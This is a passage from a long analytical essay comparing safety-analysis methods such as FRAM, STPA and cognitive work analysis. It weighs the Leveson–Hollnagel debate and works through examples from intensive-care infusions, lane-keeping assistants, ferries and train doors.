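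Observers can also disagree. In Blandford, Furniss and colleagues (2020), *Intravenous infusion practices across England and their impact on patient safety*, local staff observed how nurses gave drugs through a drip. The researchers trained the observers, held debriefs and reviewed the data, but acknowledged that observers at different hospitals may still have judged errors differently. The standard they apply can vary as well. Furniss (2018) reports departures from each hospital's own policy and differences between those policies, so the same action could count as a deviation in one hospital but not in another.

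An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, describes a related bias. Analysts who compare imagined with actual work usually record the steps that a worker skipped but overlook the extra checks that the worker added. Correcting for this bias can introduce another. In the study in the next example, the analysts were so keen to avoid fault-finding that they deliberately set ordinary mistakes aside.

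### FRAM, with an example from intensive care

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) helps analysts look for how one person's shortcut affects another person's work, which months of field notes alone do not reveal. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2024), in *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?*, describe four steps: identify the functions, describe how each one varies, examine how they are coupled, and find ways to monitor and control the variation.

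Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, analysed a 20-bed intensive care unit in the English Midlands. Doctors there prescribe on paper, and each patient generally has one nurse. The nurse programs a pump that holds a library of drugs with limits on their use, and two nurses sign to confirm they have checked the drug. The team identified 38 functions (purposeful activities by a person, a machine or an organisation), from ordering a drug to documenting that the patient received it.

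Analysts draw each function as a hexagon with an aspect at each corner. Filling in the six aspects for one function, using what Furniss and colleagues report about the ward, gives something like this:

| Aspect | What it covers | For "give the infusion" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it works on | The nurse has a filled syringe at the bedside |
| Output | What the function produces | The drug flows into the patient |
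| Precondition | What must be true beforehand | Two nurses have checked the drug and the dose |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | A pump, a nurse and a usable vein |
| Control | What guides or limits the function | The prescription and the limits in the pump's library |
| Time | When the function has to happen | The hour the drug is due, or how fast the patient is getting worse |

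Next, the analysts describe how the output of each function varies. Hollnagel suggests considering its timing (too early, on time, too late or missing) and its precision. The timing list closely resembles the four types of unsafe control action in STPA, but it also includes "on time", and FRAM analysts do not assume that the other values are bad.

Drug orders on this ward might be written or verbal. A written order gives the nurse details to work from and leaves a record, but a verbal order is faster. Doctors tend to give verbal orders at the bedside while they are busy with tasks such as life support or inserting a central line (a tube into a large vein). They often write the prescription after the emergency, so the patient may receive the drug before the prescription exists. Furniss and colleagues also found that nurses varied in how thoroughly they checked drugs and sometimes used a site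 on the patient's body that showed early signs of infection.

In the third step, the analysts connect the functions, so that the output of one becomes the input, precondition, resource, control or time of another. For instance, the order is a control on preparing the drug and on giving it, and the second nurse also checks against it. If the order is verbal, that nurse has no prescription to compare with the syringe label.

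Now suppose a patient suddenly deteriorates. The doctor calls out an order, the nurse prepares the drug at once, and a second nurse, who is also helping the patient, glances at the syringe and nods. Each of these actions is sensible in an emergency. But if the first nurse misheard the dose, both defences that would normally catch the mistake are weak at the same time.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose that 5% of infusions are emergencies, and that doctors give verbal orders and nurses shorten the check only in emergencies, each in half of them. Each variation then affects 2.5% of infusions. An analyst who treated them as unrelated would expect them to coincide in 2.5% of 2.5%, or one infusion in 1,600. But because both happen only in emergencies, they coincide in a quarter of the emergencies, or one infusion in 80, which is twenty times as often.

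Hollnagel's "resonance" goes beyond the ordinary correlation described so far. One function's variation can increase another's until the combined effect is out of proportion to any of the variations that produced it. For example, a late order can lead to hurried preparation and then to a shorter check. The diagram helps analysts find routes along which this could happen, but it does not show how likely it is.

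FRAM analysts distinguish the model, which contains all the potential variations and couplings, from an instantiation, which contains only those of one situation, such as the emergency above. After a real accident, analysts could start from the instantiation, but Sujan and colleagues recommend also building the whole model to understand how the system works when nobody gets hurt.

In the last step, analysts look for ways to manage the variation. Banning verbal orders would remove one source of it but delay treatment for the patients who need it most urgently. The unit already bought some drugs, including adrenaline, in a form that nurses can give immediately. This removes most of the preparation, where hurrying could cause harm, and doctors can still call out the order.

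### When a FRAM counts as observation-first

FRAM is a kind of model, and an analyst could draw one with 38 functions from a procedures manual without entering a hospital. The result would be work-as-imagined in a different notation. Sujan and colleagues similarly say that Safety-II depends on the analysts' perspective rather than on the method.

The study by Furniss and colleagues falls somewhere in between. They held roughly monthly meetings and workshops from September 2018 to May 2019 and walked through the process twice. Most of the detail came from co-authors who worked in the unit as clinicians. One researcher brought experience from an earlier project on infusion practices and errors in England. The model is therefore based on real work, but largely as staff described it. In this respect it is more like the STPA at the aircraft factory, whose team also included people who knew the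 work, than the names of the two methods suggest.

They also excluded the usual failure modes, such as omitting an action or doing the right thing to the wrong object, because they wanted to treat variation as inevitable and potentially useful. They acknowledge that failure modes are important and part of the whole picture. The exclusion makes sense for studying how staff handle conflicting demands. But using their model as a complete hazard analysis would be dangerous, because an analyst could miss potentially fatal errors, such as a nurse connecting the right drug to the wrong tube.

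### Whether ordinary success says anything about accidents

Leveson has attacked Safety-II at length. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) calls Safety-II "a giant step backward" and uses the name Safety III for an approach based on system theory that includes STPA. One of Leveson's complaints is that Safety-I is a straw man. Hollnagel describes Safety-I as reactive, but Leveson (2026) replies in *Safety-III* that hospitals do not wait for an outbreak before they control infections, and that engineers have tried to prevent accidents in advance for at least a century.

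Leveson is right about the history, and people sympathetic to Safety-II have partly conceded the point. Furniss and colleagues say that the contrast with Safety-I may be an oversimplification but is still useful. In *Resilience Engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities*, Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues call the contrast contested but credit it with helping practitioners and policymakers to think about safety differently. This defends the contrast as a slogan. Whether analysts learn anything about accidents from watching work go well does not depend on whether Safety-I ever existed.

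Leveson thinks observers learn little from work that goes right, partly because "going right" has no fixed connection with safety. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while polluting its surroundings, and meeting the quota more often does not mean polluting less. Observers also cannot tell from a good outcome whether slightly different circumstances would have led to an accident, and a long run of good outcomes makes people confident in a practice that may be safe only under the conditions they have met so far. Foam had struck Space Shuttles on many flights that ended well before a foam strike led to the loss of *Columbia*. Field researchers know this problem too, and some study how organisations drift towards the limits of safe work.

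Arithmetic supports Leveson on outcomes. Hollnagel and his co-authors illustrate their argument with a failure rate of one in 10,000. Somebody who watched 100 such operations would have a 99% chance of seeing no failure. They would need to see about 30,000 operations in a row without a failure to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one in 10,000.

But observers record behaviour as well as outcomes. If nurses shorten the check in one infusion out of 20, an observer who watches 100 infusions has a more than 99% chance of seeing it at least once. Analysts can therefore learn quite a lot from successful work about the behaviour that could contribute to accidents, even though they learn little about how often accidents occur. This is the best argument for observation-first analysis, and Leveson's point about outcomes does not refute it.

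Observers still have to decide which behaviour matters. Leveson points out that nobody can say whether work went right with respect to safety without first defining the hazards. An observer with no hazard in mind has no reason to pay more attention to a nurse shortening a check than to a nurse humming. Even if analysts begin with how things usually go right, as Hollnagel wants, in practice they need some idea of what could go wrong to decide which behaviour to examine.

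Leveson goes too far in claiming that hazards can be identified without understanding everyday work. Her example is an operator who leaves a valve open after maintenance. If that is hazardous, either the operator must always close the valve or designers must change the system so that an open valve does no harm. This works as a definition of the hazard, but it takes knowledge of everyday work to say whether operators do close the valve and what they are busy with when they forget. The answers may determine whether relying on the operator is good enough.

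Leveson and Hollnagel also disagree about causes. According to Hollnagel, success and failure happen in much the same way. Leveson objects that different results must have different explanations, and that a corroded tank or a daydreaming driver has nothing to do with approximate adjustments. Her objection works against a theory of all accidents, but the 2015 version of Safety-II is more modest. In that version, failures and malfunctions explain some bad outcomes, and combined variation is a better explanation of others. In the intensive care example, a verbal order and a quick check could precede either a rescue or an overdose, depending on whether somebody misheard the dose. The mishearing is the kind of explanation Leveson asks for, but it makes little sense without knowing how the order was given and checked.

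Leveson says that drawing a FRAM diagram produces a specification of a system, and that analysing the specification is a separate task for which FRAM lacks a mathematical foundation. Examining every state is impractical for all but very simple systems. Her group found that a specification of an aircraft collision avoidance system had at least 10⁴⁰ states. She adds that neither of the two Hollnagel books she based her critique on uses functional resonance to explain a real accident.

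The last point comes from reading only those books. Furniss and colleagues cite several FRAM analyses of accidents and near misses by other researchers, starting in 2007. The point about analysis is harder to dismiss. Slater, who favours combining FRAM with other methods, says in *The Full Set* (2025) that adding numerical data to each function lets analysts simulate how small variations spread. That would meet part of the objection, but only if the numbers were good, and most ethnographic notes contain none. Without numbers, FRAM depends on an analyst recognising a dangerous combination in the diagram. STPA also depends on the analyst's judgement for loss scenarios, but it guides the search with a list of hazards, which FRAM does not require.

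### Design, adaptation and the missing evidence

Part of the disagreement is about who should keep a system safe. Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020), a blog post written during a workshop on Leveson's methods, summarises her view as being that design should ensure safety and that accidents are invariably due to design error. Hollnagel and his co-authors expect every design to be incomplete and call people "the adaptive solution". Leveson worries that this leaves nurses and pilots responsible for hazards that somebody should have removed. Her worry is reasonable, because a carmaker could cite drivers' skill at overpowering its lane-keeping assistant as a reason not to fix the assistant.

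Leveson and Hollnagel agree more about observation than the polemics suggest. Leveson accepts that operators have good reasons to depart from procedures, and she wants designers to make such variation harmless. She also credits data collection during operations with an important role in making aviation and nuclear power safer. Hollnagel and his co-authors want to keep many existing methods. The remaining disagreement is mostly about order. Leveson would define the hazards first and use observation to check the assumptions behind the design, while Hollnagel would study normal work before deciding what threatens it.

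Other critics ask whether any of this prevents harm. In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) examined Safety-II and two related movements in workplace safety. He found no peer-reviewed evidence that their propositions were valid, concluded that nobody knew whether they reduced injuries, and argued that they offered no new practical methods. Cooper calls his article a position paper, and it is one-sided, but a single good trial would have refuted its central claim that the evidence was missing.

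Defenders of Safety-II can reply that the evidence for traditional interventions in patient safety is not much better. Sujan and colleagues describe it as "mixed at best". They also share some of Cooper's concern, and warn that people are adopting Safety-II out of enthusiasm, without rigorous evaluation. They cite Verhagen, De Vos and Sujan (2022), *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, on how hard it is to turn descriptions of everyday work into improvements and to show that the improvements helped.

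Cooper attacks a broader claim than hazard analysis needs. Even if Safety-II fails as a management programme, observation can be worth doing if it reveals hazards that are missing from the documents. The infusion study is modest evidence that it can, since nurses gave a drug before the prescription existed, a practice unlikely to appear in any procedure. The study does not show that knowing about this practice prevented harm.

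Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, criticizes the literature of both camps for dealing with risk only to a limited degree. An observer may come back from a ward with forty variations, and an STPA team may produce several hundred scenarios, but neither list shows what to fix first. Leveson deliberately gives probability little emphasis because she doubts that anyone can calculate it accurately for complex systems. Observers can at least count how often something happens, though a frequent variation is not necessarily dangerous.

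Observation-first analysis takes time and resources. An airline has to train auditors and give up cockpit seats, and an ethnographer may need months to understand the work well enough to observe it usefully. In *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods*, Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021) interviewed or held focus groups with 29 safety experts. Participants valued the detailed recommendations that a Safety-II perspective could provide, but some found FRAM time-consuming and complex, and some did not understand the concepts behind it. In *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare*, Sujan, Pickup and de Vos (2022) warn that gaps in the guidance can lead to misuse and disappointing results.

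FRAM lacks a rule for when to stop adding detail, whereas the four types of unsafe control action give an STPA team a stopping point. A FRAM team can always split a function or observe a nurse for another shift, so someone has to decide that 38 functions are enough.

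## Middle positions: mapping what is possible, and combining methods

People can do a job in more ways than any procedure or fieldwork can cover. Jens Rasmussen, who came to human factors from control engineering, and Kim Vicente, who developed his ideas, proposed describing the limits that any workable behaviour has to stay within. Other researchers use both model-first and observation-first analysis and pass results between them.

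### Prescribed, observed and possible behaviour

A normative model prescribes how people should work, and a descriptive model records how they do work. According to *Cognitive work analysis across system life cycle*, a formative model describes the limits on how people could reasonably work but does not specify sequences of actions.

"The driver signals, then crosses the white line" is a normative statement, and "Most drivers on this road cross without signalling" is a descriptive one. A formative model would instead set out the limits on any manoeuvre. The car has to stay on the tarmac and keep its distance from the cyclist and oncoming traffic, and it cannot turn more sharply than its tyres allow. Drivers can stay within those limits whether or not they signal. They can also do so by waiting behind the cyclist for a mile, even if no engineer prescribed that and no observer saw it.

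Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes a similar progression in research on decisions. Economists first worked out what a perfectly rational person would choose. Psychologists then catalogued people's departures from that choice as biases. Later, researchers studied how experienced people act in familiar surroundings. Rasmussen thinks safety research on "human error" belongs to the middle stage, because it still describes behaviour as a departure from a norm.

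He considers written instructions a poor norm because they leave many choices open and the people who write them usually consider one task at a time, whereas workers handle several at once. Civil servants can therefore strike by following the rules. For the same reason, investigators can easily find someone after an accident who broke a rule by following established practice.

### Cognitive work analysis

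Rasmussen's group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark developed cognitive work analysis, a method for mapping these limits. Naikar (2011), in *Cognitive Work Analysis*, recounts how the group started in the early 1960s with the reliability of nuclear reactor equipment and found that accidents still happened with extremely reliable hardware. They reviewed 29 nuclear cases and 100 from air transport, and attributed about three quarters of the accidents to human error. The errors arose in unfamiliar situations that designers could not have anticipated. In nearly all of them, the workers could have coped if they had known the actual state of the system. (The reviewers, of course, knew afterwards which part of that state mattered.)

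Nobody can write a procedure for a situation that nobody has foreseen. The group therefore wanted designers to show workers the limits and let them find their own way within them. The method has five phases, each covering one kind of constraint. For a driver with a lane-keeping assistant, they might give something like this:

| Phase | Constraints it covers | When passing a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
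| Work domain analysis | The surroundings, including the system's purposes and equipment | The width of the road, the grip of the tyres, the need for everyone to arrive unhurt |
| Control task analysis | What has to be done | Keep clear of the cyclist and of oncoming cars |
| Strategies analysis | The ways of doing it | Move out at once, or slow down and wait for a gap |
| Social organisation and cooperation analysis | How the work is divided and coordinated | The driver judges the gap, but the assistant can steer too |
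| Worker competencies analysis | Human abilities and limits | A driver watching the cyclist may miss a lamp on the dashboard |

The white line is missing from the table because crossing it is possible and often acceptable. A designer working from these constraints would have little reason to treat every unsignalled approach to the line as drifting. But the cyclist is in the table only because the analyst chose to analyse passing a cyclist. The abstraction hierarchy, the usual tool for work domain analysis, links a system's purposes to its physical parts, but someone still has to decide what to include in it.

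Leveson's safety constraints are also limits on behaviour. STPA analysts ask which commands would violate them, whereas cognitive work analysts also map the actions they allow. Analysts who map limits still need to watch people. The Risø researchers studied how technicians found faults in electronic equipment before settling on a way to represent a work domain, and Naikar says cognitive work analysis depends on observing real work.

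The best evidence for the method comes from ecological interface design, in which designers use some of its concepts to build displays. Naikar reports that controlled experiments found better performance with these displays than with existing ones in many types of system. The experiments tested how well people operate a system, so they provide little evidence of how well analysts find hazards. Industry has also used cognitive work analysis to design teams and training, but those uses lack empirical evaluation. Naikar adds that the method is hard to learn and to perform well, which has held back its adoption.

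### Drift towards the boundary

Rasmussen's 1997 paper is better known for its picture of how work becomes dangerous. He draws the possible ways of working as a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the company, crossing the second gives people more work than they will accept, and crossing the third, the boundary of acceptable performance, can lead to an accident.

People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movements of gas molecules. Managers push workers to cut costs and avoid bankruptcy, and workers themselves prefer less effort. Both pressures tend to move work towards the third boundary. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while someone keeps them up.

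His main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Equipment added by a shipyard, overweight lorries and excessive passenger numbers had all impaired the ship's stability. Managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth and docking procedure were different, and they were pushing to save time. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, but none of them could easily see the combined effect. Rasmussen concludes that if the crew had avoided the final mistake, something else would probably have triggered the accident later.

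Safety measures can hide the drift, because when a system has several defences, people who let one lapse see no immediate effect. Suppose a hospital makes 100 dosing errors a year, and two nurses independently check each dose, each missing one error in 100. An error would get past both about once a century. If one nurse stops checking, an error would get through about once a year, but until that happens, the results look the same as before. Whether one nurse can safely rush a check therefore depends on what the other nurse is doing.

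Drift is a problem for both starting points. A control structure and an ethnographer's account of a ward can both be accurate at first and wrong five years later. Observers can also miss what happens elsewhere in the system. Someone watching the *Herald*'s car deck might have learned nothing about the shipyard.

The evidence for drift is weaker than the diagram makes it seem. Rasmussen relies on court reports from disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. These reports leave out companies that faced the same pressures and had no disaster, so they cannot show how often drift ends in an accident. The diagram also has no scale, so managers cannot use it to tell how close they are to the edge.

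Rasmussen prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. He expects wider safety margins to disappear as people adapt to them, and gives anti-lock brakes as an example. But making the boundary visible requires knowing where it is. He wrote that analysts could calculate this for tightly structured systems such as power plants, but that it was still a research problem for less structured work.

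### What the methods can pass to each other

The same paper suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Rasmussen wants analysts to identify everyone who helps control a hazardous process, and then find out what each person is trying to achieve, what information reaches them, whether they are competent to act on it and whether safety is a priority for them. An STPA team would recognise most of this as a control structure, but filling it in takes fieldwork.

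For the lane-keeping assistant, fieldwork might add a controller to the model that the engineers forgot, such as a garage that realigns the camera after replacing a windscreen. It might also remove feedback from the model. If a researcher riding along notices that the driver's hand covers the dashboard lamp, the model's arrow from the assistant to the driver is wrong while the hand is there.

Analysts can also pass results from the model to the observers. An STPA team might list "the nurse starts the infusion before anyone has compared the dose with the doctor's order" as an unsafe control action. An observer who has read the list knows to stand where the check happens. But the observer may then look only for what is on the list and miss the tape over the sensor, so it would help to leave part of each visit unplanned.

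### Monitoring the model's assumptions

Leveson (2015), in *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, turns the auditing of design assumptions into a monitoring programme based on leading indicators, meaning warning signs that an assumption has failed or is weakening. Leveson and Thomas's handbook has a chapter on these indicators.

Leveson starts from Rasmussen's idea of drift and argues that decades of work on general indicators, such as maintenance backlogs, have brought little progress. NASA was collecting 600 measures a month just before it lost *Columbia*, and none helped predict the loss.

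Some of her examples come from TCAS, a system that warns airline pilots of possible collisions and tells them to climb or descend. Its specification assumes at most 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 within five nautical miles, over a period of 20 years. Many of the system's calculations depend on that figure, so engineers would have to redo them if the sky became more crowded. Air traffic records are enough to check the density assumption. The designers also assumed that pilots would suppress the instructions to climb or descend only during take-off or on final approach to parallel runways. The model-first analyst needs an observer to check that assumption, because it depends on what pilots actually do.

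For each indicator, Leveson wants a record of the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it fails. A carmaker would decide in advance how many unsignalled line crossings should lead it to change the lane-keeping software. This matters because people tend to explain away bad news. Two years before a chemical plant at Bhopal released poisonous gas in 1984, an audit found that its alarms and other safety devices were inoperable or inadequate, and the company did not make sure that anyone fixed them.

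Leveson would choose what to monitor by asking whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is. She concedes that plausibility could be seen as a stand-in for likelihood. Her example supports that reading, since she would ignore a meteorite hitting an aircraft because it has never happened and nothing has made it more likely. The test also produces long lists. An early version of the approach, applied to NASA's safety management, identified 250 risks, although most did not need continual checking.

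She also reports a trial by Dokas and colleagues at a drinking water plant. Using an extension of STPA, they identified 43 warning signs, only six of which the plant was already using. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to their safety system. This is decent evidence that analysts working from a model can find things that experienced operators are not tracking, but it would take years of operation to establish whether the 14 signs give warning of accidents.

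Analysts can derive indicators from a FRAM model too. *Developing Leading Safety Indicators using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method* does this for the transfer of hazardous materials between road tankers and storage tanks. Such indicators could track how much ordinary work varies, even when no written assumption has failed.

### STPA's questions on a FRAM diagram

Published combinations of FRAM and STPA are rare. *A Review of the Application of FRAM and STAMP Approaches* (Mofidi Naeini and Nadeau, 2022) found 59 papers that combined FRAM or STAMP with some other method, but only one that combined the two. That paper, *FRAM/STPA* (Toda, Matsubara and Takada, 2018), starts from a FRAM model and applies STPA's four types of unsafe control action to the aspects of the model's functions.

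The function "give the infusion" from the intensive care unit can show how this works. Applied to two of its six aspects, the questions might produce these answers:

| STPA's question | Control: the prescription | Resource: the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No prescription exists when the infusion starts | No nurse is free to start the infusion |
| Given, but unsafe | The prescription has the wrong dose | The nurse does not know this pump |
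| Too early or too late | The doctor writes it after the emergency | The nurse arrives after the drug is due |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The nurse keeps following it after the doctor has changed it | Another patient's alarm calls the nurse away halfway through |

In ordinary STPA, the team asks these questions about commands, so it might not consider a nurse being called away halfway through until it looks for causes. Here the team finds the problem as soon as it reaches the nurse's row in the list of resources.

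Toda and colleagues report that their method found hazards at a railway crossing that STPA had missed. After a second case, on cars changing lanes, they added the keywords "too much" and "too little". STPA already covers commands of the wrong strength under "given", but separate keywords make analysts less likely to forget them. The keywords also suit resources, which are often quantities.

The railway result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the method's inventors reported it and a second search of the same crossing will probably find something new with any method. A fairer test would give a second STPA team the same extra hours.

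### Cost, theory and distortion

Combining methods can multiply the work. The infusion model had 38 functions, so asking four questions about each function's six aspects would make 912 questions, or 1,368 with the two extra keywords. Many aspects would be empty, but analysts would still have to check them. Running both methods in full would also take a long time, since neither the aircraft factory's STPA nor the infusion team's FRAM was quick. A hybrid proposed for mining would combine parts of several methods to avoid running each in full.

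How much the extra work improves an analysis is hard to tell. Nearly every combination in Mofidi Naeini and Nadeau's tables improved the analysis in some way, but researchers seldom publish combinations that added nothing, so we would expect roughly this result even if many combinations were useless. The reviewers say that the combined methods have support only in the contexts where researchers tried them.

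The theories behind the methods are easier to combine than the quarrel between Leveson and Hollnagel suggests. The same overdose can involve both an unenforced constraint and a combination of ordinary variations. In the intensive care example, the hospital had no way to ensure that the second nurse knew the intended dose, and a verbal order coincided with a hurried check. Leveson's account also includes Rasmussen's idea of drift, in which operators adapt and safeguards weaken over time.

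The conflict arises when the team has to make a recommendation. If monitoring shows that nurses often start before the prescription exists, one analyst may see a broken safeguard and another may see staff saving lives. Leveson's scheme allows for an assumption that was wrong from the start, so following it does not require the hospital to discipline the nurses. But neither theory settles how much delay is worth accepting for a written order, so a combined team has to decide that on the medical facts.

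Distortion seems to me a more serious problem in the published combination than theory.

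## How the choice of abstraction decides which hazards can be found

Toda and colleagues' combined method applies the same questions to a prescription and a nurse. "Stopped too soon" makes sense for both, but when a nurse stops a task because another patient's alarm goes off, nobody has given a bad command. A team that records the event as a bad command may try to correct the nurse when the ward needs more staff. The distortion comes from treating two different things as the same, which every description of a system does somewhere, whether an engineer drew it or an ethnographer wrote it.

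### When safe and hazardous states look the same

An abstraction f assigns each detailed state s of a system to a coarser state f(s). Suppose someone could label every detailed state safe or hazardous. Analysts could then state the hazard exactly in the coarse description only if no coarse state contained both safe and hazardous states, meaning that f(s) differs from f(t) whenever s is hazardous and t is safe.

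Some cars have lane centring, which steers continuously to hold the car in the middle of the lane, whereas a lane-keeping assistant acts only near the edges. Suppose such a car is entering a bend on a motorway. It is in the middle of its lane at a legal speed, and lane centring has just switched itself off. Whether anyone is about to steer depends on the driver's grip and on what the driver expects:

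| | Driver thinks lane centring is on | Driver knows it is off |
|---|---|---|
| Hands resting lightly on the wheel | Hazardous: nobody is going to steer | Probably safe: the driver tightens their grip and steers |
| Hands holding the wheel firmly | Doubtful: the driver may feel the change in time, or may hold the wheel straight | Safe |

A description that covers only position, speed and whether lane centring is on puts all four cells into one state. If the analysts call that state safe, they miss the hazard in the top-left cell. If they call it hazardous, they must forbid lane centring from ever switching off in a bend, even when the driver has deliberately taken over. Adding grip helps a little, but the top row still contains both a hazardous state and a probably safe one.

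STPA considers the driver's expectation, but only late in the analysis. Analysts leave beliefs out of the context of an unsafe control action and add them afterwards as causes. This works well if the table of unsafe control actions already has an entry for lane centring switching off in a bend. But if the team has marked that case as safe, they have no reason to ask what the driver believed.

This illustration is not a published theorem, and it assumes a complete list of detailed states, which no real analyst has. But it explains why the full table drawn up for tired drivers on motorways could still miss the cyclist. Computer searches have the same limit. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) presents a method for generating complete sets of unsafe behaviours from a model, but if the engineers who built the model merged the four cells, the search will not find the case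 of the driver who thinks lane centring is on.

Analysts also cannot avoid the problem by including every variable, because each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, and twenty of them give more than a million. They have to merge states, which does no harm as long as each merged group contains only safe states or only hazardous ones. But they usually have to decide which states to merge before they know which are hazardous.

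### Where the system ends

Leveson gives the example of an automatic door. For the door alone, the obvious hazard is that it closes on someone. In a building, people also need to get out in a fire, so a reasonable rule is that the door opens whenever someone presses its button. On a train, the same rule could let a passenger fall onto the track. An analyst who models only the door and its button would represent a train at a platform and a train at full speed by the same state, "someone has pressed the button".

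When the system boundary includes the whole train, the analyst can state both hazards but finds that the rules conflict. The doors must not open away from a platform, yet passengers must be able to escape between stations. Leveson leaves the designers to reconcile these rules. They could not have seen the conflict if one team had studied only fires and another only doors.

Wataru Suzuki's 2025 MIT thesis, *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement for Semi-Automatic Train Operation*, describes a similar case from Japan's plan to automate part of the driver's work on the Tokaido Shinkansen. In this scenario, a train can depart with an undetected passenger standing between the train and the platform doors without any component failing. Someone analysing either set of doors alone might find that it had closed correctly with nobody in the doorway.

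Leveson advises drawing the boundary around what designers can influence, but this leaves some important conditions outside everyone's analysis. A company may build a chemical plant far from any town, and people may later build houses next to it. The plant's engineers can prevent a release of gas, but the local government controls whether houses are built nearby. If everyone analyses only their own part, nobody will distinguish a release over empty fields from one over a housing estate. Leveson therefore wants the larger sociotechnical system analysed before its components.

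### Detail, time and the number of controllers

Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a coarse control structure and refining it. They group two or three pilots into one "flight crew" and replace individual buttons and levers with broad commands such as a climb. This is harmless for many questions, such as what happens when the autopilot changes mode without informing either pilot. But an analyst who treats the crew as a single controller cannot describe one pilot pulling the nose up while the other pushes it down. Refinement would reveal this conflict, unless the team refines only the parts where the coarse analysis has already found problems.

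The time scale can hide hazards in the same way. A description in steps of five seconds, from "the assistant is steering" to "the driver is steering", does not distinguish a clean handover from one in which nobody steered for about a second. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 31 metres in that time. A description of only the handover also omits the hour before it. Monkhouse considers a driver who has let the car steer for so long that, when it signals for help, he or she first has to work out whether to brake or change lane. A driver who had to take control five minutes into the journey might do much better with the same warning.

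### What the links mean

Two analysts can agree on the parts of a system and still find different hazards, because the lines between the parts mean different things in their diagrams. In a control structure, lines pointing down are commands and lines pointing up are feedback, while in FRAM a coupling means that one function depends on another. Chemical engineers use HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), which, like STPA, prompts analysts with guide words. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* points out that HAZOP applies them to flow diagrams. For the reactor whose catalyst valve opened before its water valve, an engineer using a flow diagram would ask about missing water, while one using a control structure would ask about a missing command.

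A haptic steering wheel shows how much the choice can matter. The assistant's torque is a command to the front wheels, but the driver also feels it and draws conclusions from it. In one of Monkhouse's scenarios, a driver sees an object far ahead, feels the wheel move and assumes that the car has detected the object and is steering around it, when the car is only adjusting its position in the lane. Analysts who draw the torque only as a command will ask whether it is missing, wrong or late, and they may find no problem, because the torque is right for keeping the lane.

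Dependence is harder to fit into a control structure. The assistant depends on the paint on the road, but neither controls the other. Leveson and Thomas allow lines that are neither commands nor feedback, so an analyst can include the paint in the diagram. But as with the nurse who is called away, an STPA team will probably not consider worn paint until it looks for causes. A FRAM analyst would list the markings early, as something the function "detect the lane" needs.

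### Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy

The examples so far might suggest that a more detailed description always separates more hazards. Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy shows why that is wrong. It describes the same system five times, from what it is for down to what it is made of. For a car with a lane-keeping assistant, the levels might be:

| Level | What it describes | In the car |
|---|---|---|
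| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Everyone arrives unhurt |
| Abstract function | The quantities and priorities that have to balance | Distance from other road users, and the tyre grip needed and available |
| Generalised function | What has to happen, whatever the equipment | Steering, finding the lane, informing the driver |
| Physical function | What the equipment can do | The camera detects lines, the motor produces torque and the column turns the wheels |
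| Physical form | What the equipment is like and where it is | The camera's position, the size of the motor, the condition of the paint |

Each level provides the means to the ends in the level above. From any entry, an analyst can read up the table to see why it is there and down to see how the system achieves it. By contrast, dividing a car into a steering system, and the steering system into a motor and a column, produces smaller parts without explaining what they are for.

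Even if an engineer records the motor's torque to three decimal places, a push that saves a dozing driver can look identical to one that sends a car towards a cyclist. The two pushes differ at higher levels of the hierarchy, where one increases the car's distance from danger and the other reduces it. But an analyst who looks only at those levels cannot tell whether a car left the road because its motor failed or because its camera was dirty. Rasmussen's solution is to keep all five descriptions and move between them.

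Asking why a part is there can also reveal a hazard in replacing it. A steering column turns the front wheels and lets the driver feel what the assistant is doing. Engineers who consider only the first function may replace the column with an electronic connection that turns the wheels just as well but, as in input mixing, no longer lets the driver feel what the assistant is doing.

Leveson's group also uses a hierarchy similar to the one in cognitive work analysis. The slides for the conference paper *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) place a system's purpose above its design principles and its architecture, with "why" pointing up and "how" pointing down.

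### The driver beside the assistant

Leveson and Thomas show authority in a control structure by placing each controller above what it controls, so an analyst would normally draw the driver at the top, the assistant below and the car at the bottom. Monkhouse and Ward (2024), in *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control*, argue that this layout suits supervision, as in an industrial control room, but not a car that the driver and automation steer together. Their examples include the haptic lane-keeping assistant and the input mixing described earlier. In these cases, the driver may supervise the assistant and work alongside it at the same time.

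Monkhouse's 2022 thesis describes the alternative in detail. It divides driving into three levels and lets both the person and the machine act at each. Redrawing the lane-keeping diagram in this way gives something like the following:

| Level and typical time scale | The driver | The assistant | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy: minutes or hours | Chooses the route and whether to use the assistant | Has no part | Nothing |
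| Manoeuvring: a few seconds | Decides to move out around the cyclist | Decides to return the car to its lane | The car's path |
| Control: milliseconds | Turns the wheel | Applies torque to the wheel | The steering wheel |

At each level, analysts also include what the driver and the machine sense, what they expect and how far the two differ. For every driving task, they record who does it, who monitors it and who is responsible for keeping it safe. Each of these roles can fall to a different combination of person and machine. In Monkhouse's main example, a highway system that combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, the car keeps itself in the lane, but the driver is responsible for safety.

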